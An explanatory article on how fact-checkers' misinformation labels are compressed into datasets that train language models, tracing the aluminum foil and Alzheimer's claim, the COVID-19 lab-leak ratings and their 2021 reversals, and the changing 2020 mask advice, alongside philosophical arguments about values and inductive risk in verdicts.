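# Claims labeled misinformation whose status later changed, as training data for language models

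## What are misinformation labels, and how can values enter a factual verdict?

A misinformation label is a short rating, such as "false" or "misleading," that a fact-checker, health agency or online platform attaches to a claim, a post or a source. Platforms use labels to decide how widely to distribute a post. Researchers collect them into datasets from which language models, the systems behind chatbots, can learn. Each label reduces a verdict to a category, with or without the reasons. The verdict is the judgment on whether a claim is true, false, misleading or unproven.

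A verdict has changed if the body that issued it, or the authority that body relied on, later withdrew, softened or reversed it. The best-known cases come from the COVID-19 pandemic and concern the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory and the early advice on face masks. A changed verdict does not prove the claim true, because a fact-checker who withdraws a "false" rating may have concluded only that the evidence never justified such a firm rating. The claim can remain unproven or even unlikely.

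### From a post to a row in a dataset

Many fact-checkers have handled the claim that cooking in aluminum foil causes Alzheimer's disease, and its wording varies slightly from one stage of the process to the next. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2023) reproduces a social media post stating that some of the metal can get into food, and that raised aluminum levels "have been linked to" osteoporosis and Alzheimer's. The paper's dataset of 6,388 such posts, CLAN, pairs it with a fact-checker's summary: "Cooking in Aluminum foil causes Alzheimer's Disease." The summary replaces "linked to" with "causes" and omits osteoporosis. There are decent reasons for this rewording, since an insinuation is hard to check and many readers will take the post to mean that foil causes the disease, but the verdict then applies to a slightly different claim from the one posted.

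Most of the reasoning is in the fact-check article. The fact-checking site Snopes broke the claim about aluminum foil and Alzheimer's into parts. It confirmed that foil releases aluminum into food, and that heat and acidity affect how much. It doubted that much of this aluminum reaches the brain, because healthy people absorb only 0.06% to 0.4% of the aluminum they swallow, and about 1% of the body's aluminum is in the brain. It left open whether aluminum in the brain raises the risk of Alzheimer's, describing the connection as "far from settled science."

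At PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, a writer then recommends a rating and a panel of at least three editors decides, according to Adair (2013), *Principles of PolitiFact*. The editors put the burden of proof on the person who made the claim, and they use only the evidence that was available when the person made it. Both rules are defensible, but a reader cannot see either of them in the word "False." Curet (2022), *Evidence does not support link between Alzheimer’s and aluminum*, applied them to a related Facebook post, which blamed fluoride for making the body hoard aluminum. The headline reports only a lack of support, but Curet rates the claim False, which PolitiFact defines as "not accurate." The rating is a stronger assertion than the headline, and it depends on the rule that the person who made the claim must prove it.

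Other fact-checkers gave different verdicts on claims that cooking with aluminum foil causes Alzheimer's. Science Feedback's *It’s safe to use aluminum foil when cooking food* gives a foil post from March 2024 the verdict "Inadequate support." The health site THIP chose "Mostly False," after quoting a neurologist who advised against cooking in foil at all. Africa Check found "no evidence" that the correct use of foil causes Alzheimer's and called the claims false. THIP was more concerned about aluminum leaching into food than Science Feedback was, but all three agreed that nobody had shown foil to cause the disease, and they differed mainly in how they labeled that lack of proof.

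A platform may now act on the rating. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* lists six options for posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. "Unproven" is not among them. False means "no basis in fact," and Meta's examples include an accusation made without evidence as well as reports of events that never happened. A fact-checker who thinks a claim merely unsupported has to squeeze it into a neighboring category or leave it unrated. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company sharply cuts the distribution of posts rated False and adds a notice, though it does not remove posts merely because a fact-checker rated them. It extends the notice to near-identical copies but generally not to posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change of phrasing can change whether a claim is true. (As of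 April 2025 Meta was ending this program in the United States and keeping it elsewhere.)

Dataset builders are often less careful about phrasing than Meta. Much of their material comes from ClaimReview, code that fact-checkers add to their web pages so that software can read the result. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* requires a short summary of the claim, preferably under 75 characters, a rating in words and a link to the article, which is where the reasons for the rating stay. Google once recommended a field for the date of the fact-check too, but Search Engine Roundtable reported that it dropped the field from the guide in September 2022 because its search results did not use it. Google has since removed these fact-check results from its search pages, which annoyed the fact-checkers described in Poynter (2025). The collections built on the markup are still large. The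 Duke Reporters' Lab offers the metadata of more than 200,000 fact-checks for download, and *CimpleKG*, a database from a European research project, held about as many in April 2024, from 77 fact-checkers.

The Snopes article has an entry in that European database. CIMPLE Explorer, the public tool for browsing the database, displays a link, a date in November 2016, a list of topics, a claim and the words "not credible." The claim is that cooking with foil can make people ingest aluminum, "which is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease." Snopes had confirmed the ingestion but called the risk unsettled. The label applies to both parts, and someone who sees only the entry won't learn that the weakest part of the claim was the dose. CIMPLE Explorer displays "uncertain" for nearly the same claim when checked by Vishvas News, another fact-checker.

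Researchers who combine fact-checks from different sources usually merge the ratings too. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) describes a collection in which the number of labels ranged from 2 at one source to 27 at another, and notes that most datasets leave out the journalists' written justifications. When the Social Media Lab, a university research group, sorted 6,593 COVID-related fact-checks from 2020 into four categories, it put 99 different ratings under "False" and 51 under "Misleading." *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) maps 61,514 claims onto a five-step scale from False to True, with no step for "unproven." *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) uses data from 38 websites, some of which gave no date for the claim or for the check.

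This loss is avoidable. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 claims that keeps the speaker, the date and a written justification, and has separate labels for "not enough evidence" and for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Annotators had instructions to use only documents published before the claim, and a second annotator had to reach the same verdict from the collected evidence alone. Even with these safeguards and access to the same web, when new annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, the agreement score was 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four labels, that score corresponds to the same verdict about 71% of the time.

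### How a language model learns from text

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model, which predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable, minimizing the sum of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. If many pages follow the foil claim with the word "False," training raises the probability of "False" in that position. The formula doesn't measure whether the word was correct or how old it is. A model can also learn dates and reasons, but only if the text includes them.

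Fine-tuning on examples continues the process with a smaller set of inputs, each paired with a desired output. Sundriyal and colleagues did this with 5,341 pairs from CLAN, including the foil post. Training on that pair made the sentence with "causes" more probable as a response to a post with "linked to." If a developer uses claims as inputs and labels as outputs, any reasons left out of the pairs cannot influence that round of training.

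Preference training usually comes later. Human or AI raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In a common version, a second model learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. If a rater prefers the answer that dismisses the foil claim, the comparison looks the same in the data whether the rater chose it because the evidence favors it or because it seemed the more responsible thing to tell people.

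### Values, evidence and the risk of error

Philosophers of science have argued about those two kinds of reason since the mid-20th century. Under the value-free ideal, social and ethical values may influence which projects scientists take on and which methods are ethically acceptable, but not what scientists conclude from the evidence. Only "epistemic" values, such as a theory's simplicity, scope and explanatory power, may influence the conclusion. The philosopher Heather Douglas recounts in *Values in Science* how the ideal took its full form in reply to an argument, made around 1950, that scientists could not meet it.

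Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists must make value judgments to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. On Rudner's account, setting the evidence threshold, the level of probability at which someone accepts or rejects a claim, requires a value judgment about how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but we would settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

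Scientists could try to avoid these value judgments by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to accept, as Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and must have found the evidence for that good enough. Douglas thinks this reply shows that Jeffrey's proposal reduces the problem without removing it. The matter is simpler for misinformation labels because they hardly ever report probabilities, and a rating of "False" doesn't include one.

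Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived the argument using the philosopher Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk", which means the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Douglas holds that scientists run this risk well before they reach a conclusion, even when they describe their data. The main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 after dosing rats for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the results from the female rats' livers. Pathologists examined the same slides of those livers on three occasions and counted the following numbers of rats with tumors.

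| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | 1978, Dow | 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Nobody repeated the experiment, though the 1990 team used a newer classification of liver changes. Its seven pathologists could not agree on how to apply it and resorted to majority votes. Some slides are borderline. A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and regulators may then set limits that are too lax, harming public health. Counting every doubtful growth as cancer makes false alarms more likely, and industry then pays for regulation it did not need. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved this, because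 livers from the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning. Douglas argues that the pathologists had to weigh the consequences of an error because they could foresee them.

The table does not show how anyone weighed the evidence. A pathologist with real doubts and a high threshold for "tumor" could have produced the low counts of 1990, and so could one who wanted dioxin to look safe. Douglas accuses nobody of the latter, but distinguishes two roles for values in order to permit the first kind of reasoning and forbid the second. In an indirect role, values help decide how much evidence is enough, given how bad each kind of error would be. In a direct role, they count as reasons for or against the choice itself. Douglas rejects a direct role in choosing what to believe, because wanting a claim to be true is not evidence that it is.

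Douglas does allow values a direct role when scientists choose what to study, when they rule out a method because it would harm people, and when a society decides what to do with the results. Similarly, Adair explains that PolitiFact picks claims that are significant and likely to spread. A fact-checker may properly check a claim because it could hurt someone, but the possible harm cannot make the claim false. Selection also affects the mix of labels in the data. About 57% of the training claims that Schlichtkrull and colleagues assembled are labeled "refuted," against 28% "supported," because journalists tend to check claims that look wrong.

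When a "false" label becomes training data, it may reflect either of the two roles. The fact-checker may have examined the studies, considered the consequences of a mistake and found the evidence against the claim strong enough, or may have applied the label because they thought people shouldn't believe the claim. The label's role can also change when it is used to train a model. Even if a fact-checker set the threshold carefully, a developer can train the model on the label alone, using it in place of the evidence the fact-checker weighed.

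## What happened to the labels on the COVID-19 lab-leak claims?

In February 2020 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, ranked four ways the pandemic could have begun. He thought a natural origin was the most likely, followed by an accident during legitimate research ("Good science, bad safety"). He considered the accidental escape of an engineered weapon less likely, and a deliberate release "very unlikely." The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in May 2021 that Cotton posted the list after the Washington Post published an online story accusing him of spreading a "debunked" conspiracy theory.

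Three of Cotton's four scenarios involve a laboratory, and each requires different evidence. Showing that a release was deliberate requires evidence of intent. If scientists engineered the virus, its genome may show traces of the editing. If a natural virus infected someone who was studying it, the genome would look natural, so an investigator would need laboratory records or early cases among the staff. Some cases fall between these two, because researchers can change a virus without editing it if they grow it repeatedly in cells or animals. In 2020, several fact-checkers and reporters mistakenly treated evidence against engineering as evidence against every kind of laboratory accident.

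### The verdicts of 2020

On February 19, 2020, 27 public health scientists published a statement in The Lancet, a medical journal, condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin." Whether a natural virus that escaped from a lab would count as having a natural origin is unclear, and few reporters asked. Alan Miller, the founder of the News Literacy Project, reviewed the coverage for Poynter (2021) and pointed out a conflict of interest. The scientist who organized and drafted the statement had been involved in funding the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion, partly with US government grants. A public records request revealed this only months later.

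A paper by five scientists, "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2," followed on March 17. Fact-checkers quoted its claim about engineering, that the virus was "not a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus." Some of the five had recently thought otherwise. Michael Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, reproduces their private messages in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026). One of them, Robert Garry, was puzzled by the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the genome that helps the virus enter cells, and wrote, "I really can't think of a plausible natural scenario." Scientists may change their minds within weeks for good reasons, and the early doubts do not make the paper wrong. But a fact-checker who quoted its conclusion could not have known how divided the five had been.

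Four days later, USA Today published a fact-check headlined "Did the coronavirus originate in a Chinese laboratory?" and rated the claim False. According to a 2023 Fox News article, which is hostile to fact-checkers but quotes them at length, USA Today's reasoning was that it had found no evidence "that the virus was created in a Chinese laboratory." That is a reason to doubt that the virus was engineered, but the headline and rating applied to any laboratory origin.

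PolitiFact was more careful in the body of its article than in its rating. On September 15, Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had worked at the University of Hong Kong, told Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the virus was man-made and that the Chinese government had released it on purpose. Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, rated the "man-made" claim Pants on Fire, PolitiFact's harshest rating, saying that the genome "rules out" manipulation. Some experts in the article were less certain. Anthony Fauci, then head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had described the evidence as "very, very strongly leaning" against manipulation, and a World Health Organization (WHO) spokeswoman called an animal origin "probable, likely." Funke also conceded that a virus under study in Wuhan might have escaped by accident. Readers who saw only the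 rating, or the false-information label that Facebook put on Carlson's clip, would not have learned of that possibility.

### When Facebook's ban began

Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made in February 2021, though some accounts give April 2020. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) described Facebook's policy as of April 16, 2020. Facebook removed misinformation that could lead to imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. It put warnings on other posts that fact-checkers had rated false and reduced their distribution. Facebook later added updates to the top of the same page. On February 8, 2021, it added "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured" to the list of claims it would remove, and on May 26, 2021, it took that claim off the list.

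The ban therefore lasted 107 days. *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021) similarly reported a "nearly four-month ban" at the time. The April 2020 date probably comes from the date on the original post.

Two Facebook policy managers explained the basis for the ban in Brief19's *Facebook's Approach to Covid-19 and Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), listing "man-made" among the common hoaxes that several of the company's fact-checking partners had debunked. Facebook had turned a group of ratings into a rule for deleting posts, and a moderator could apply the rule without seeing the fact-checkers' reasons or Funke's concession about an accident. Read literally, "man-made or manufactured" doesn't cover the escape of a natural virus. Yet Miller and AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) both described the ban as covering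 claims of a laboratory origin, so even reports of the correction conflated the claims again.

### Why the labels changed in 2021

USA Today was the first to change its label. According to Fox, it went from False to Partly False in February 2021, under the new headline "Coronavirus not man-made or engineered but its origin remains unclear." The newspaper cited "updated reporting," but the change looks mostly like a correction of careless wording. USA Today still rejected the claim that the virus was engineered, but it withdrew its verdict on other kinds of laboratory origin, which it had never had much evidence against. Official opinion had not shifted in favor of a leak either. That same month, the leader of a WHO team in Wuhan called one "extremely unlikely."

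Opinion shifted in May. On May 5 the science writer Nicholas Wade argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the lab-leak theory deserved serious consideration. On May 14 the journal *Science* published a letter in which 18 scientists called for an independent investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported on May 23 that, according to US intelligence, three workers at the Wuhan institute had sought hospital care in November 2019. Three days later President Joe Biden announced that the intelligence agencies considered both an animal origin and a laboratory accident likely scenarios, and gave them 90 days to investigate further. The report about the sick workers was the main new evidence, but the agencies later concluded that many diseases could have caused the symptoms and that the illnesses supported neither theory.

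PolitiFact withdrew its rating of Yan's claim on May 17, nine days before Biden's order. The order therefore did not cause the withdrawal, although Common Dreams (2021), in an article critical of the new enthusiasm for the theory, repeated a report that it had prompted fact-checkers to change course. PolitiFact explained that its sources had asserted that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that this was "now more widely disputed." It was responding to scientists who were now willing to disagree in public, and it cited no new finding about the genome.

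PolitiFact also applied a new standard. It now considered Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute." Its usual rule puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so it could have rated an unsupported claim False. Instead it removed the fact-check from its database, kept the text in an archive, and referred readers to a longer report in which it found "nothing conclusive" about the origin. Some research datasets still carry the old rating. Yan had alleged that the virus was engineered and deliberately released. Neither allegation had gained much support, so the withdrawal did not vindicate Yan. The idea that a natural virus had escaped by accident had become more respectable, and Funke had never ruled it out.

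FactCheck.org, another American fact-checking organization, had less to correct. According to Fox News' *Fact-checkers in 'embarrassing position' after lab leak theory about-face*, it had called the same claim "unsubstantiated," and in May 2021 it added an editor's note acknowledging that a lab leak was possible.

Facebook ended its ban on the day of Biden's announcement, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts. Here, too, a new authority brought about the change. An investigation that has just begun can't show that a claim is true, but it is a fair reason to stop deleting the claim. Facebook's original grounds for the ban had also weakened, because PolitiFact, one of its partners, had withdrawn its verdict.

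On May 28 the Washington Post corrected its story about Cotton, removing "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" because "then as now, there was no determination about the origins of the virus." The Post was correcting careless wording, and it was unusually frank in admitting that the evidence had never justified the label. In its new headline, which appears in The Hill's *Washington Post issues correction on 2020 report on Tom Cotton, lab-leak theory*, the Post called the idea a "fringe theory that scientists have disputed," an odd description two days after the president had named it as one of two likely scenarios. The New York Times did not change a similar story about Cotton.

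Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University whom the Post had quoted in 2020, told the Democrat-Gazette that "all evidence available today was available twelve months ago." Ebright favors the lab-leak theory and had an interest in saying so, but the Post's own correction supports his claim in the case of the Cotton story. Other editors did cite new developments. The Post added a note to a 2020 video citing "several new pieces of evidence," including that some prominent scientists had become more receptive to the theory. The news site Vox added a note to an April 2020 article saying that "scientific consensus has shifted," but the next sentence reported much less than a new consensus, only that some experts now thought the theory worth investigating.

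NewsGuard, a company that rates websites and sells its data to customers including AI developers, made the most precise correction. Its policy was to call the lab leak "unsubstantiated" and the claim that the virus was man-made "false." After the news of May 2021, it reviewed its write-ups of 246 websites that mentioned the virus's origin. According to a June 17, 2021 note in its *Coronavirus Misinformation Tracking Center*, 225 of the write-ups followed the policy. In the other 21, NewsGuard had misdescribed what the site claimed, called the lab leak a "conspiracy theory," or grouped it with the false claim. It apologized and corrected all 21. The problem was again careless wording, and NewsGuard did not change its standard. It also reported that no site had received its lowest rating solely for promoting the lab leak. Its list of myths still includes the claim that the virus is "a manmade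 bioweapon."

Kelly McBride, who heads Poynter's ethics center, told Miller that many journalists had disregarded the theory because President Donald Trump was promoting it, which was a common source of the careless wording. Trump's record of false statements was a reason to ask for more evidence before repeating a claim, but it was not evidence of what had happened in Wuhan.

### Where the dispute stands

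The origin of the virus remains unproven, and official assessments now conflict. In January 2025 the CIA joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in judging a laboratory origin the most likely. As many as five other US intelligence bodies lean towards a natural origin or are undecided. FactCheck.org describes this split in *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* and adds that all three agencies reached their conclusion with low or moderate confidence and disagree about which laboratory it was. Nobody outside the agencies knows exactly what information they relied on, so it's hard to tell whether new evidence changed the CIA's assessment. There is much less disagreement about whether the virus was genetically engineered. According to a report declassified in 2023, nearly all the agencies agreed that it was not.

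In April 2025 the Trump administration redirected covid.gov, until then a public health site, to the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), which presents a laboratory leak as the "true origins" of the disease. This verdict came from a new authority and is far more certain than the intelligence assessments that the White House cited in its defense. The following month, FactCheck.org called each of the page's five supporting arguments incorrect or misleading. One was that the virus has a feature "not found in nature," presumably the furin cleavage site. No other known SARS-related coronavirus has this site, but more distant coronaviruses do.

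The reply is weaker on another point. The White House claimed that the virus entered the human population only once, and FactCheck.org answered with a 2022 paper in *Science* that found at least two separate jumps from animals. Weissman argues that errors in that paper's code and logic reversed its conclusion. The scientist FactCheck.org quotes most often in the reply is Joel Wertheim, a senior author of the paper. The article discloses his authorship, an improvement on 2020, but it relies heavily on a participant in the dispute.

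The WHO's 27-member advisory group on new pathogens reported in June 2025, after three years of work, that "the weight of available evidence" favored a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group lacked much of the information it needed to assess a laboratory leak, and it considers that question "inconclusive" until the information arrives. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, concluded that "all hypotheses must remain on the table."

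Most virologists are more confident than that. They rely chiefly on evidence from the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, where traders sold live animals. The NPR report *Animal spillover?* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes the main studies. Two papers published in *Science* in 2022 included a map of the earliest known cases, which clustered around the market. The researchers argue that if the outbreak had begun at the laboratory, cases would have spread out from there. A 2024 study in *Cell* found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible wild animals in the same part of the market. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on these papers, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a virus from a laboratory would produce this pattern by coincidence. The main weakness of the case is that nobody has found an infected animal. Defenders answer that the authorities closed the market quickly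 and mostly tested the wrong species.

FactCheck.org cites some evidence of how widely scientists share this view. In a 2023 commentary, 156 scientists found "no compelling evidence" for a laboratory leak, and in a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, scientists overwhelmingly favored a natural origin.

### The documents of 2026

Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released nearly 400 pages of documents on June 18, 2026. Her office's press release, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treats a leak as established and accuses Fauci of manipulating the agencies' assessments. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that has sued for such records, is more restrained in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. The group found that the press release "went further than what the documents themselves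 appear to show."

In an assessment dated May 27, 2020, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concluded that the Wuhan institute had everything necessary for the accidental release of a modified virus. They gave "equal weight" to that scenario, the accidental release of a natural virus, and natural emergence, and did not conclude that a leak had happened. They were keeping these claims separate in the same spring that USA Today put a single label on all of them. In an email from March 2020, another analyst urged colleagues to set "a very high threshold" before concluding that researchers had enhanced the virus. Asking for more evidence before making a grave accusation is what Douglas means by an indirect role for values.

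In July Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican and longtime critic of Fauci, released 1,141 pages of Fauci's writings (Washington Examiner, *Rand Paul trolls Fauci over diary entries*). Paul stressed a diary entry from January 26, 2020, in which Fauci wrote that the market "was not the source, it was the amplifier," and took it as proof that Fauci had privately rejected the account he gave in public. But Michigan Public (2026) pointed out that the entry continues, "Having said that, somewhere the virus jumped from animals to humans," so Fauci doubted that the market was the source but still believed the virus came from animals.

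The diary also records a call with scientists on February 1 at which "there was not total agreement" about the origin. In a later entry, reproduced in Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026), Fauci is "almost certain" of a natural origin but keeps an open mind about a leak. PolitiFact judged that Fauci's private views largely matched his public ones. FactCheck.org reached a similar verdict in *Paul Distorts Fauci’s Diary Entry About COVID-19 and Wet Market* (2026), and repeated that the question is open but the scientific evidence supports a natural spillover. The documents from both months are mainly evidence of what officials thought in 2020 and do little to settle where the virus came from.

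### A numerical case for a research-related origin

Weissman's paper, from October 2026, argues for a laboratory accident using numerical estimates that a critic can check one at a time. The proposed accident is the escape of a virus from work like that described in DEFUSE, a 2018 grant proposal from a group that included the Wuhan institute. The group proposed to build hybrids of SARS-like viruses and test them in human cells and in mice with a human-like receptor. Drafts discussed adding furin cleavage sites. A US defense research agency declined to fund the proposal, but Weissman estimates a probability of about 0.8 that such work went ahead anyway. Because the hypothesis is that an engineered virus escaped by accident, it falls under the "man-made" claim that NewsGuard and USA Today still rejected in the 2021 corrections, not the milder claim that they reopened.

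The method is Bayes's rule, which starts with the odds of a research origin before looking at the particular evidence and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. That factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if the virus came from research, divided by the probability of seeing it if the virus came from nature.

| Evidence | Probability if from research | Probability if natural | Factor |
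|---|---|---|---|
| A new SARS-like disease in 2019 (starting odds) | 1/140 | 1/20 | 1/7 |
| First outbreak in Wuhan | 0.8 | 1/100 | 80 |
| No animal host found | 1 | under 2/7 | 3.5 |
| Virus well adapted to humans from the start | not given | not given | 3 |
| Recently inserted furin cleavage site | 1/2 | under 1/6 | 3 |
| Spacing of sites where laboratory enzymes cut the genome | not given | not given | 3 |

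The product is about 1,100 to 1 in favor of a research origin. Weissman thinks the starting odds could be wrong by a factor of ten or so in either direction, so he averages the resulting probabilities over a wide range of starting odds. This lowers the odds to 85 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%, because readers who begin very skeptical of a leak still end up with real doubts.

That average allows for uncertainty about the starting odds, but the other factors also depend on judgment. Weissman calls them conservative and explains why larger numbers would be defensible for several of them. Someone who found the last four uninformative would have only the location, which gives odds of 80/7, or about 11 to 1, before averaging and about 5 to 1 after. The significance of the location is also disputed. Wertheim argues that a spillover in the countryside would probably have died out, so a large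 city with a wildlife trade is a natural place for an outbreak to take hold. Weissman replies that Wuhan has only about 1% of the region's urban population and an even smaller share of China's wildlife trade.

The biggest disagreement is over the cluster of cases at the market, which Weissman leaves out of the main calculation. Weissman notes that the Bayesian analyses that favor a natural origin all depend on a huge factor for the cluster. Adding Worobey's 1 in 10,000 to the table as another factor would change the odds from 1,100 to 1 for research to about 9 to 1 for nature. Weissman thinks the cluster deserves far less weight, because markets elsewhere in Asia have had large outbreaks that people brought in. None of the 457 animals sampled at the Huanan market tested positive, and many of the early patients had no known connection to it. Those patients also tended to live near the market,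 which leads Worobey and Wertheim to the opposite conclusion.

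## What happened to the verdicts on face masks?

Health agencies advised healthy people against wearing masks in early 2020 and changed their advice within months. Platforms then began to delete posts that repeated something close to the original advice. The order was the opposite in the lab leak case, where fact-checkers and platforms first rejected a claim and later backed away from that verdict.

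People confused three statements about masks. "Masks do not work" is a strong factual claim. "There is not enough evidence that masks work" is a factual claim about the state of the research, and it can be true even if masks work very well. "The public should not buy masks now" is a recommendation. It depends partly on facts, but also on cost and on who else needs the masks, so it can be good advice even if masks work. A fact-checker can establish whether an agency made the recommendation, but nobody can refute the recommendation itself with a trial.

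### The advice of 2020

The WHO's earliest guidance, *Advice on the use of masks the community, during home care* (January 29, 2020), said that a medical mask was "not required" for people without symptoms, because "no evidence is available on its usefulness to protect non-sick persons." The WHO also worried about cost, supply and a false sense of security that might lead people to neglect washing their hands. It advised against cloth masks "under any circumstance" without giving a separate reason.

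On February 29 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, went further, tweeting "STOP BUYING MASKS!", as 10News reported. He said masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, but if health workers couldn't get them, "it puts them and our communities at risk!" Many readers wondered why a mask would protect a nurse and not a shopper. One possible reason is that nurses spend hours close to sick patients and are trained in fitting masks, but Adams did not give this explanation.

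The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was more careful. Its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, last reviewed on March 3, did not recommend masks for people who were well, but made no claim about whether a mask would protect them. It recommended masks for people with symptoms, to protect others, and called them "crucial" for health workers.

A month later the CDC reversed its advice. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings*, dated April 3, advised people to cover their faces in places such as grocery stores, where keeping a distance was difficult. The agency cited "new evidence" and listed seven studies, all on infection and transmission, especially by people without symptoms. None was a trial of masks, and the CDC's view of masks had hardly changed. It already believed that a mask on a sick person protected others. Once it accepted that many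 infected people do not know they are infected, the same reasoning applied to everyone. It still reserved surgical masks and N95 respirators (closer-fitting masks that filter at least 95% of fine particles) for health workers.

The WHO took two months longer. On April 6, it said in *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) that there was "currently no evidence" that masks protect healthy people in the wider community. It acknowledged limited evidence of a benefit for healthy people who lived with a patient or attended mass gatherings. The studies it cited for this all predated the pandemic, the earliest dating from 2004, so its unqualified "no evidence" in January was already too strong. The WHO also stopped opposing cloth masks and made no recommendation for or against them.

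The June 5 edition of WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) advised governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading and people could not keep apart. It suggested fabric masks for most people, and medical masks for those over 60 or with certain illnesses. Yet it repeated that widespread use was "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence." It based the change in advice on studies of transmission without symptoms, observational evidence, the difficulty of distancing, and "individual values and preferences."

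It is consistent to call the evidence for masks weak and still recommend them. A precaution with little downside can be worth taking on weak evidence if the disease is dangerous enough, so values play an indirect role by affecting how much evidence is enough. The WHO was even more explicit about health workers who wear masks for a whole shift, writing that the wish to prevent infections might outweigh both the discomfort and "the current lack of evidence."

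### How far did the shortage shape the message?

Officials gave two explanations for the early advice. Around the time of the CDC's reversal, Adams attributed the change to new knowledge: "Now, we've learned about this disease" (interview in AccuWeather's *CDC reverses stance on whether Americans should wear face masks*). The other explanation was the mask shortage, and CNN's *Amid Growing Coronavirus Concerns, US Surgeon General Wants Americans To Stop Buying* had described the February tweet as a response to it. In a June 2020 interview with the financial site TheStreet, Anthony Fauci acknowledged that health officials had been worried about supplies for medical staff.

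In March 2020, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that people would stop trusting officials who called masks useless to the public and vital to doctors. Some later critics accused officials of knowing that masks worked and lying to save them for hospitals. The evidence for that is thin. In a private email of February 5, 2020, released the following year, Fauci told a former health secretary that a typical drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping out the virus. He probably believed this, since he had little reason to mislead a former colleague who wanted travel advice.

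The shortage seems to have affected how confidently officials spoke. It was a good reason to ask people not to buy masks, but it had no bearing on whether masks work. The WHO mostly treated the two issues separately, listing supply among the drawbacks of community masking. Adams did not, and flatly denied a benefit that was uncertain. He could have tweeted, just as briefly and more accurately, that masks might help people a little but nurses needed them more.

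### When old advice became misinformation

By late April 2020, a fact-checker could rate the CDC's own former advice "False". A Facebook post of April 27 appeared to show a University of Pittsburgh Medical Center web page stating that the CDC did not recommend masks for healthy people. PolitiFact's *To fight COVID-19, CDC now says wear masks in public* (Kertscher, 2020) rated the claim False because the CDC had changed its advice on April 3. The rating was right for that date but would have been wrong four weeks earlier, and it was about what the CDC recommended, not whether masks work. Similarly, Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020) found people still sharing Adams's early comments in April and May, after he had changed position.

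Platforms then wrote rules about the effectiveness of masks. Twitter banned falsehoods on the subject in December 2020, according to Associated Press' *Twitter cracks down on COVID vaccine misinformation* (2021). Facebook's start date is less clear. An NPR report of February 8, 2021, carried by Michigan Public, listed the claim that masks don't prevent the spread of COVID among those Facebook had just banned, but Rosen's announcement of the change does not mention masks. Meta (2022) later traced its concern to January 2020, when health experts warned the company about false claims on masking. The date is odd because the WHO was about to tell healthy people that they did not need masks.

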